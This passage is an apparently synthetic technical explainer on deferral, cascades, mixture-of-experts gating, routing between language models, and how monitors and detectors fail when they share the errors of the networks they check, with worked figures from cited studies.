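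Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the gate inside the classifier by adding an output for "defer". Their basic loss is:

L = −log p_y − m log p_defer

Here p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class, and m is 1 if the other party was right on this training example and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose for inputs like x, class k is correct with probability η_k and the other party is right with probability q. The average loss is lowest when p_k = η_k / (1 + q) and p_defer = q / (1 + q). "Defer" then has the largest output exactly when q is greater than every η_k, which is the rule above with the cost set to zero.

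For example, if "dog" is correct with probability 0.7, "cat" with probability 0.3, and the specialist is right with probability 0.8, the three outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers to the specialist. The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to learn these probabilities. Training also requires a record of the specialist's right and wrong answers.

### Confidence cascades

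A cascade is simpler to build. The main network answers first, and the system passes the input to another network only if the main network's confidence is below a threshold. FrugalGPT, a cascade for language models, tries cheaper models before more expensive ones and uses a trained scorer to decide when to stop.

In a cascade, the first model runs on every input. If a small model uses 1 unit of compute per query, a large one uses 10, and the cascade passes on 30% of queries, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. A gate that chose between the same models before either had answered would use an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units. The extra 0.3 units let the cascade base its decision on the small model's actual answer.

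The main network's confidence estimates how likely that network is to be right, which is only one side of the deferral rule. This may be enough when the second network is better on nearly everything, as a much larger language model often is. It works less well when the second network is a specialist, because the specialist also can't answer many of the inputs that lower the main network's confidence.

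Cascades can also fail to save money when the second model is stronger. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the FrugalGPT cascade with Qwen3-235B as the cheaper model and GPT-5 as the stronger one. FrugalGPT was among the methods that did poorly at cutting costs without losing accuracy, compared with always using GPT-5.

### Training the gate and the experts together

Developers chose the training examples for each specialist described earlier. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, left that choice to training. Their gate is a network that scores each of several "expert" networks and uses softmax to turn the scores into proportions p_i.

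Earlier systems compared the target d with a blend of the experts' outputs o_i:

E = ‖d − Σ_i p_i o_i‖²

If the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 6 and 14, the blend is exactly right and the error is zero, although neither expert has learned the answer. Jacobs and colleagues instead treat p_i as the probability of choosing expert i alone, and average the separate errors:

E = Σ_i p_i ‖d − o_i‖²

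The error in the example is now 16, and each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. A modified version gave better results:

E = −log Σ_i p_i exp(−½‖d − o_i‖²)

With this modification, training moves expert i's output o_i towards the target d in proportion to h_i × (d − o_i), where h_i is the expert's share of the sum inside the logarithm. Suppose two equally weighted experts are 1 and 2 units from the target. Their shares are 0.82 and 0.18, so their corrections are 0.82 and 0.36, and the closer expert learns faster. With the averaged error, the corrections would be 1 and 2, and the farther expert would learn faster.

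The gate learns at the same time. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, show that the correction to the gate's raw score for expert i is proportional to h_i − p_i. For the better expert this is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, so the gate will give that expert more weight on similar inputs, and the expert will then learn more from them.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels from 75 speakers, using two measured frequencies as inputs. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and different experts learned to separate different pairs. Every system classified 90% of the test examples correctly, but mixtures of four or eight experts needed about half as many passes through the training data as ordinary networks of similar size. At the end of every run, only two or three experts had noticeable weight, even in mixtures of eight.

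In Jacobs and Jordan's experiments, separate experts learned to control a simulated robot arm when it carried light, medium or heavy loads. The gate received the identity of each load as its input. Predicting from a photograph whether the main network will fail is much harder.

### Relative and absolute scores

A softmax gate compares the experts only with one another. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give proportions of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do raw scores of −8 and −10, because the proportions depend only on the difference between the scores. If the cat-or-dog network has a specialist for blurred photographs and the input is a picture of an airplane, the gate still picks one of the two networks, and either one gives a wrong label.

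An absolute score, such as the reconstruction error that Pomerleau used to choose between road networks, can rule out every network for a given input. An estimate of each network's chance of being right is also an absolute score, but a gate that simply picks the highest estimate can't reject them all. It chooses the first network whether the two estimates are 0.95 and 0.90 or 0.08 and 0.05.

Absolute scores let a developer add abstention as an option with a fixed loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and calling a person has a loss of 0.3, the system should answer only when some network's chance of being right is above 0.7. This works only if the estimates are accurate for the input at hand. A gate trained on cats and dogs may estimate a high chance of success for an airplane.

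### Experts inside language models

Many large language models contain gates and experts within their layers, a design called a sparse mixture of experts. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common version, in which the gate scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is:

y = Σ_{i in top k} g_i(x) E_i(x)

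Here E_i(x) is expert i's output and g_i(x) is its weight. The model does not run the other experts on that token, so it can have far more parameters than it uses at any one time.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) summarises a dispute about whether experts in a mixture-of-experts model respond mainly to text from particular subjects, such as mathematics or law. Some researchers report that they do, while others conclude that the gate reacts to surface features, such as which token it receives.

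Evidence from OLMoE, an open model, suggests that both vocabulary and context affect which neurons are used. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected 6.25% of the neurons for each subject area and measured how much the selections overlapped. The overlap between different subjects was 23.68%. It rose to 48.24% when the comparison used only tokens that occur in all 18 groups of texts, so differences in vocabulary explain part of what looks like specialisation by subject. But the same tokens still led to different neurons in different subjects, so context matters as well.

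The number of tokens an expert receives can also be misleading, because the expert may contribute little to the layer's output for those tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures separately which tokens the gate sends to an expert and which words the expert's output makes more likely. *SAE Interprets MoE* splits a layer's output into many narrow features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each output with only a few active features. It then calculates how much each expert contributes to each feature. In the model it examined, the experts specialized in narrow features rather than broad subjects.

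A developer therefore can't assume that such a model contains an expert for a subject it often gets wrong. The gate also works token by token inside a layer, so it doesn't select which network should answer the whole question.

### Routers between language models

A router chooses one of several complete language models to answer each query. A simple router uses the nearest-neighbour method. It converts the query into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, and finds the most similar queries in a set that all the models have already answered. It then picks the model that did best on those queries.

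Routers can also take price into account. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) choose the model with the highest r − λc, where r is the predicted quality of its answer, c is the predicted cost and λ is the weight given to cost. For example, if λ is 0.05 for each cent, a model with a predicted quality of 0.90 and a predicted cost of 2 cents scores 0.80. A model with a predicted quality of 0.85 and a predicted cost of 0.2 cents scores 0.84, so the router picks the second model.

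Benchmarks compare a router with the best single model answering every query. They also compare it with an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best configuration was 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark. The top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and the nearest-neighbour method was among the leaders every time. Most of the gap came from queries that few models can answer. On RouterBench, these were 13% of the queries but accounted for 64% of the gap.

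More training did not help much. Lu and colleagues increased the number of training queries from about 23,000 to 302,000, represented the queries with a larger network, and fine-tuned that network for routing. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points across eight routers but remained 13.27 points below the oracle.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) compared routers against both reference points, using eight small models with 0.5 billion to about 7 billion parameters.

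| | Best single model | Oracle | Gain from the best router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 1.4 points |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 2.6 points |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 1.5 points |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 2.3 points |

The routers recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. The samples had 200 or 300 questions each, and after correcting for picking the best of several methods, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out a true gain of zero.

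### Why the oracle is out of reach

An oracle chooses between the networks based on which answers are right, information that no router has when it chooses. In the opening example, a gate that identifies every hard input yields 9,350 right answers. If the two networks' errors are independent within each group, at least one network is right on 98% of the easy inputs and 88% of the hard ones, so an oracle yields 9,700. A gate that only separates easy inputs from hard ones cannot gain the extra 350.

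Lucky guesses also raise the oracle's score. If eight models guess independently on questions with four options, each is right 25% of the time, but at least one is right on 90% of the questions. The oracle gap is then 65 points, although no router could do better than chance. Real models are more accurate than this, but the same effect raises their oracle scores on multiple-choice tests.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five versions of a vision-language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. They estimated an oracle gap of 0.113, of which sampling noise could reproduce 0.096.

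Lu and colleagues checked for noise by sampling ten answers from each model and counting a query as solved only if most were right. About 93% of the gap remained. This test removes luck that varies between attempts, but a model that chooses the same option every time without knowing the answer can still be right by chance. Part of the remaining gap may therefore be impossible to predict from the query.

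### How much broad task types explain

Routers may get most of their benefit from recognising the type of task. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, twice on 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. On 29 questions, the best model overall failed at least once, but another model was right both times. Assigning a fixed model to each type of task recovered 21 of the 29. Choosing a model for each combination of task and language recovered two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated router.

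Lee chose the models for the table using the same 294 questions on which he scored it, which makes the table look better than it would on new questions. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect the quirks of those sources. Small gains in such tests mean little, because 5.37% of the individual scores changed in the second run even though the settings were identical.

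*SeLMRoute* (2026) reports a similar comparison on questions held out from training, using 20 small models from *LLMRouterBench*. A router that used only the question's category (mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or emotions) reached an average accuracy of 71.08%. The best router, which used 16 detailed judgements about each question, reached 72.08%. That was 5.7% better than the best single model in relative terms, but 22% below the oracle.

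Knowing the broad type of task does not help to find the one model that can answer an unusual question. *LLMRouterBench* reports that, on questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

### Comparison with the best single model

Always using the strongest model is hard to beat when one model leads on most tasks. In a pool of 13 large models from 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy. The best router in *LLMRouterBench* improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4% in relative terms. It could also match that accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, because cheaper models did as well as GPT-5 on some mathematics and general questions.

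Several other routers were less accurate than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter's commercial router had an average accuracy 24.7% lower in relative terms. It chose from a different and larger set of models, but the set included GPT-5, so the router could have always chosen GPT-5.

### Routers on unseen tasks

A router learns from the queries in its training set and can choose poorly when the task changes. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three tasks absent from their training data. Two earlier routers scored an average of 44.55% and 52.45%, while always using the largest model scored 64.50%. The paper's own router, BARP, scored 66.08%, though it did not beat the largest model on every task. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found smaller losses in its tests on unfamiliar queries. A nearest-neighbour router lost 2.63 points and a linear one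 lost 6.67, measured by the area under a performance curve.

Torti and colleagues investigated why the nearest-neighbour method fails. RouterBench combines several collections of questions. When all of them were in the training set, 95.5% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own collection. When the query's own collection was missing, an average of 78.4% of the neighbours came from a single other collection. That collection was similar in subject or format but was rarely the best guide to which model to use.

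They then replaced the embeddings with hidden activations from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads the query without answering it. The table gives the average of r − λc over 13 values of the cost weight λ, for collections not used in training.

| | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

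The router beat the best single model on both benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT, when it used hidden activations, but not when it used text embeddings. The gain was smaller on SPROUT, which is the fairer test because Torti and colleagues chose which layer's activations to use after exploring RouterBench. The score combines quality and cost, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more right answers.

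## When the monitor shares the main network's blind spots

The usual argument for adding a monitor multiplies two small numbers. It rests on four premises:

- The main network is wrong on few inputs, say 5%.
- In tests, the monitor misses few bad cases, say 10%.
- The monitor misses the main network's errors no more often than it missed the bad cases in those tests.
- An alarm leads to something safe, such as calling a person.

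The conclusion is that only 0.5% of inputs end in an undetected error. In general:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(miss | error)

This equation is always true, but a developer makes an assumption by filling in the last term with a miss rate measured on other inputs, such as artificially distorted pictures. If the monitor actually misses 60% of the inputs that the main network gets wrong, the undetected-error rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, and failure coverage falls from 90% to 40%. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that the monitor's misses are independent of the main network's errors.

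Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Two networks' errors can fail to be independent even if the networks share nothing but their inputs. Suppose a second cat-or-dog network acts as the monitor and raises an alarm when its answer differs from the first network's. With only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so the monitor misses any error that both networks make.

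| | Share of inputs | First network wrong | Second network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pictures | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard pictures | 10% | 41% | 55% | 22.55% |
| All pictures | 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

Within each row, the two networks' errors are independent. Over all pictures, the second network is wrong on 10%, but on 46% of the pictures the first network gets wrong, because most of those are hard.

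### Programs written separately

Software engineers relied on the same assumption decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight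 and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one such test was expected.

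Some pairs did far worse than the average suggests. One of the Irvine programs was right on 99.9% of all tests, but its 936 failures included all 323 tests that one of the Virginia programs failed. Comparing the two might still have caught some of the shared failures, because a test counted as failed if any of 241 output values was wrong, and the two programs may have got different values wrong.

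The shared failures came from similar mistakes rather than shared code. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but doesn't work with numbers of limited precision. Several forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

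The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings, and the two researchers defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a partial replication by Hatton also found dependent failures, and that Hatton later showed such systems can still bring useful gains. The monitor that misses 60% of errors is also useful, since it lowers the undetected-error rate from 5% to 3%.

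Measuring the dependence is hard when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Measurement is easier when the main network is wrong on 5% of inputs, because a thousand labelled inputs then contain about 50 errors and the developer can count how many the monitor misses. If it misses 5 of the 50, a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate still runs from about 3% to 22%, and the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

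### Correlated errors between language models

Many developers use one language model to check another, often from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies do make different mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

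When both models in a pair got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

These figures are only one part of a monitor's miss rate. If a second model raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the first model's, then:

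P(miss | error) = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

Suppose a second model flags the first model's answer whenever its own differs, and it is wrong on half of the first model's errors. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, which is the Helm average, the second model misses 30% of the first model's errors. If its errors were independent of the first model's, with an overall error rate of 10% and random choices among three wrong options, it would miss only 3.3%.

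Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. However, on Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also uses the probabilities models give to each option.

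Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake, and these questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. But shared mistakes can also mislead a monitor. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct, so models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high.

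Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine language models acting as judges, which grade or label texts in place of people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts a group of n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

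For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), so no vote among them could have produced the right label for those items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

Using different models reduces the correlation between judges' errors but does not remove it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. The ten judges in the paper's main set were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

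The error rates of 5% and 10% from the opening example show how much such correlations matter. The chance that both networks are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)) = 0.005 + 0.065ρ

With a correlation of 0.38, both networks fail on about 3% of inputs, so the monitor misses 60% of the first network's errors. With a correlation of 0.24, the figures are about 2.1% and 41%. Correlations measured on judges may not hold for other tasks, but even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of independent errors.

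### Features that do not separate familiar from unfamiliar

A monitor built as a branch can share the main network's failures for a more direct reason. It reads the main network's features, so if two pictures produce the same features, the monitor must give them the same score, however the branch is trained.

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of pictures from those classes correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have, so training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A monitor that measured how far each picture's features were from the nearest class average, corrected for how much the features vary, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537,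 barely better than chance. The softmax baseline has the same limitation, because the main network computes its logits from these features.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features of larger networks retain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They then tested it on new pictures of both kinds. An ordinary monitor isn't trained on the unfamiliar pictures it will receive in use, so it should rarely do better than the oracle. They treat 1 minus the oracle's AUROC as the error that no monitor using these features can avoid.

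The oracle's error shrank only slowly as networks grew. The largest network tested was a version of DINOv2 that had learned from a vast collection of internet pictures. With ImageNet as the familiar data and the hand-picked new classes of *ImageNet-OOD* as the unfamiliar data, the oracle for this network still ranked more than 5% of pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar picture in the wrong order, even though it had been given examples of the right answers.

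The oracle only approximates the true limit, because it draws a single flat boundary through the features and a more flexible classifier might find differences that it misses. A branch could also read earlier layers, which may hold details that are lost by the last layer. The figure applies to detecting new classes, so it does not directly give the share of wrong answers that a monitor would miss.

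Real monitors fall well short of the oracle for another reason. The features may contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but training a monitor only on familiar ones does not reveal which features matter. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions in the features that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC of the distance-based monitor rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for detecting the new classes made the monitor much worse at detecting textures and at detecting plants and animals from another collection.

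Training on outliers can therefore help a branch use the information in its features, but it cannot restore information they have lost. Combining two scores has the same limit if both come from the same features. When Li and colleagues added the distance score to the softmax score, detection of textures improved for some networks, but detection of the new classes and of the plants and animals did not clearly improve.

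A separate network has its own features, so it may detect differences that the main network misses. But training a second network to separate airplanes, cats and trucks would not encourage it to distinguish cats from dogs any more than the same training did for the first. The monitor probably needs different training data or a different task as well as different weights.

### Attached and separate watchdogs

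These results seem to favour separate monitors, but one experiment with autoencoder watchdogs appears to favour attached ones. *Symbiotic Hybrid Neural Network Watchdog For Outlier Detection* (Bui and Marks, 2021) compares a separate watchdog with one attached to a classifier of handwritten digits. In the attached version, the first layers feed both the classifier and a decoder that rebuilds the picture. According to the abstract, the attached watchdog performs better.

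Most of the measured advantage was in speed. Because the two networks share their first layers, on an ordinary processor training took about 28% less time and checking 20,000 pictures took about 15 seconds instead of 21. According to the paper's conclusion, the shared design only "closely matches" the separate watchdog's performance in guarding the classifier.

The reconstruction errors allow a more detailed comparison. Bui and Marks trained several attached versions, each weighting the two tasks differently, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data.

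| | Average error on digits | Average error on clothing | Clothing error ÷ digit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate watchdog | 1.05 | 6.88 | 6.6 |
| Attached, 25% weight on classifying | 1.70 | 7.37 | 4.3 |
| Attached, 50% weight on classifying | 1.98 | 6.68 | 3.4 |
| Attached, 75% weight on classifying | 2.36 | 8.31 | 3.5 |

By this measure, the separate watchdog distinguished the two kinds of picture more clearly. With equal weights, the average error on clothing was barely above Bui and Marks's alarm threshold of 6.5, so the watchdog probably accepted many of those pictures. The averages are not conclusive, though, because detection also depends on how widely the errors vary around them.

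The attached watchdog could work because its shared layers had learned to rebuild pictures as well as classify them. To rebuild a digit, the features must keep details of its shape that a classifier could discard. Pomerleau also trained his driving network's shared layer on both tasks. Li and colleagues' three-class network had learned only to classify, so its training did not reward keeping the details that separate dogs from cats.

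The test pictures were also much easier to tell apart, since a shoe differs from a handwritten digit in almost every respect. The three-class network had no need to represent the ways a dog differs from a cat. Both results can therefore hold. An attached monitor can save computation without losing much when the shared layers also learn a task that preserves detail and the unfamiliar inputs are very different from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues' result applies when the features come from classification alone and the unfamiliar inputs resemble a known class.

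Joint training slightly lowered the main network's accuracy. The separate classifier got 98.8% of the digits right, and the three attached versions in the table got 97.9% to 98.5%. Bui and Marks did not test whether either watchdog detects digits that the classifier gets wrong, so their experiment does not show which design shares fewer of the main network's errors on familiar inputs.

### Deliberately altered inputs

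Independence offers even less protection when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. An attacker can search for inputs on which both networks fail, however rare they are, so a miss rate averaged over ordinary inputs is a poor measure of the risk. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that common detectors of unfamiliar inputs failed badly on slightly altered pictures, and that training on altered examples helped.

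One might still expect it to be easier to notice that a picture has been altered than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is limited. Let ε be the largest alteration allowed, under any measure of distance between inputs. A detector, in his terms, is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust to alterations of size ε/2:

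1. Run the detector on the input, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds if the detector is robust on the original picture, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered version and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input first, but that input is also within ε/2 of the altered version and therefore within ε of the original, so its label must be right.

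Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, a receiver can detect an error when one or two digits have flipped, but can correct it only when one has, by choosing the nearer of the two messages.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust to alterations of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to alterations of size ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give a different label to any input within ε/2 of it. It may therefore reject some unaltered pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

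Both constructions are impractical because a computer cannot search every nearby picture in a reasonable time, but they need no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, a very robust detector would be about as surprising as a classifier with the same accuracy against alterations half as large.

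He used this to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. The claims for twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector, for CIFAR-10, was claimed to be 75% accurate against alterations of size 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between pictures. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and stronger attacks later defeated many of them.

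Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. The best classifier Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of its range. The theorem then implies an impractical detector with 39% guaranteed accuracy at 8/255, where a practical detector had reached 37%. At equal accuracy, the option to reject inputs roughly doubles the size of alteration a system can withstand, but it does not make a fragile main network safe.

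The theorem applies to altered versions of familiar pictures, which have a correct label to recover. It does not directly limit certified discriminators, because their guarantees cover altered pictures of unfamiliar things.

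## How reliably monitors detect trouble in tests

Most published results for monitors come from benchmarks that mix familiar pictures with pictures from other collections and measure how well a monitor's score separates the two. The results depend heavily on which collections are used and on whether the monitor has to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

### How a detection benchmark is built

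In a benchmark, one part of a familiar dataset trains the main network and another part supplies the familiar test pictures. The unfamiliar test pictures come from datasets with other classes, and the monitor gives every test picture a score. For example, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, group similar training pictures and record the lowest and highest value of each internal feature within each group. A new picture's score is the number of its features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group for the class that the main network chose.

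Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their score with others on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods on it. They divide the unfamiliar datasets into near ones, which resemble the familiar data, and far ones, which do not. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the near datasets contain small photographs of other objects, and the far datasets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

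ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it is hard to judge how similar another dataset is to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the datasets for ImageNet into "near" and "far" by how well existing detectors did on them, so low scores on the near datasets partly follow from the definition.

A benchmark can also make detection too easy. Many earlier papers tuned their detectors on the test pictures. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the unfamiliar test pictures, so a detector could learn to recognise them. The newer version uses separate classes for training, tuning and testing. It also leaves out two popular datasets whose pictures contain obvious processing artifacts, because a detector can recognise the artifacts without recognising that the class is new.

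### Extra training compared with scores from the main network

The table gives AUROC for five of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. The first three compute a score from an ordinary classifier. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance between a picture's features and the closest training features, and ASH sets most activations in a late layer to zero before computing a score from the logits. The confidence branch and outlier exposure, both described earlier, change how the main network is trained. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

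| | Softmax baseline | Nearest neighbours | ASH | Confidence branch | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 | – |
| ImageNet, far | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.84 | – |

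No method was best in every test. ASH did much worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10, but on the full ImageNet it beat every method that trains the network specially for detection, in both near and far tests. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score was better than the baseline for far pictures but worse for near ones. The confidence branch helped on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 0.72 for near pictures and 0.69 for far ones, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the baseline.

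Outlier exposure had the highest AUROC in the table on near pictures from ImageNet-200 and the lowest on far ones. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was also higher on near pictures (0.88) than on far ones (0.81). This is probably because the outliers were photographs of objects from ImageNet, which also supplied some of the near test pictures, though from different classes. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the same outliers, it became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar picture but not handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because it was hard to find outliers that did not overlap with the test pictures.

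A separate network does not guarantee better results. OpenGAN trains a discriminator to recognise unfamiliar inputs from the main network's features. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 0.54 for near pictures and 0.55 for far ones, and the AUROC for far pictures had a standard deviation of 0.16 over three training runs.

Improving the main network's ordinary training can help detection more than switching to a better score. On ImageNet, switching from the softmax baseline to ASH raised AUROC on near pictures from 0.76 to 0.78. Adding AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture, raised it to 0.82. AugMix also raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, whereas some training methods designed for detection lowered accuracy. UDG, for example, cut it from 86.4% to 68.1% on ImageNet-200.

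These tests contain only pictures of new classes and ordinary pictures of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version, in which distorted or stylised pictures of familiar classes count as familiar, so a monitor is marked wrong for flagging a blurred picture of a dog. They report that this version was a significant challenge for every method.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

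Some test pictures have the wrong label. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) examined the datasets that researchers commonly used as unfamiliar data for ImageNet and found severe problems in most of them. In some datasets, more than half of the pictures contained an object from an ImageNet class.

Suppose half of the "unfamiliar" pictures actually show familiar classes and look just like the familiar test pictures. A detector that recognises new classes perfectly ranks the other half correctly every time, but it can only rank the mislabelled half at random. Its AUROC is therefore:

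0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A perfect detector has an FPR@95 of 47.5% when half of the unfamiliar collection is mislabelled, because it accepts 95% of that half. A detector that reacts to the collection's photographic style rather than the objects could score better.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 pictures, and checked each one for familiar objects. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO as one of its two near datasets for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 pictures from one of their CIFAR test sets and 1,305 from another because the content overlapped with the familiar classes.

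### How well the main network's own outputs work

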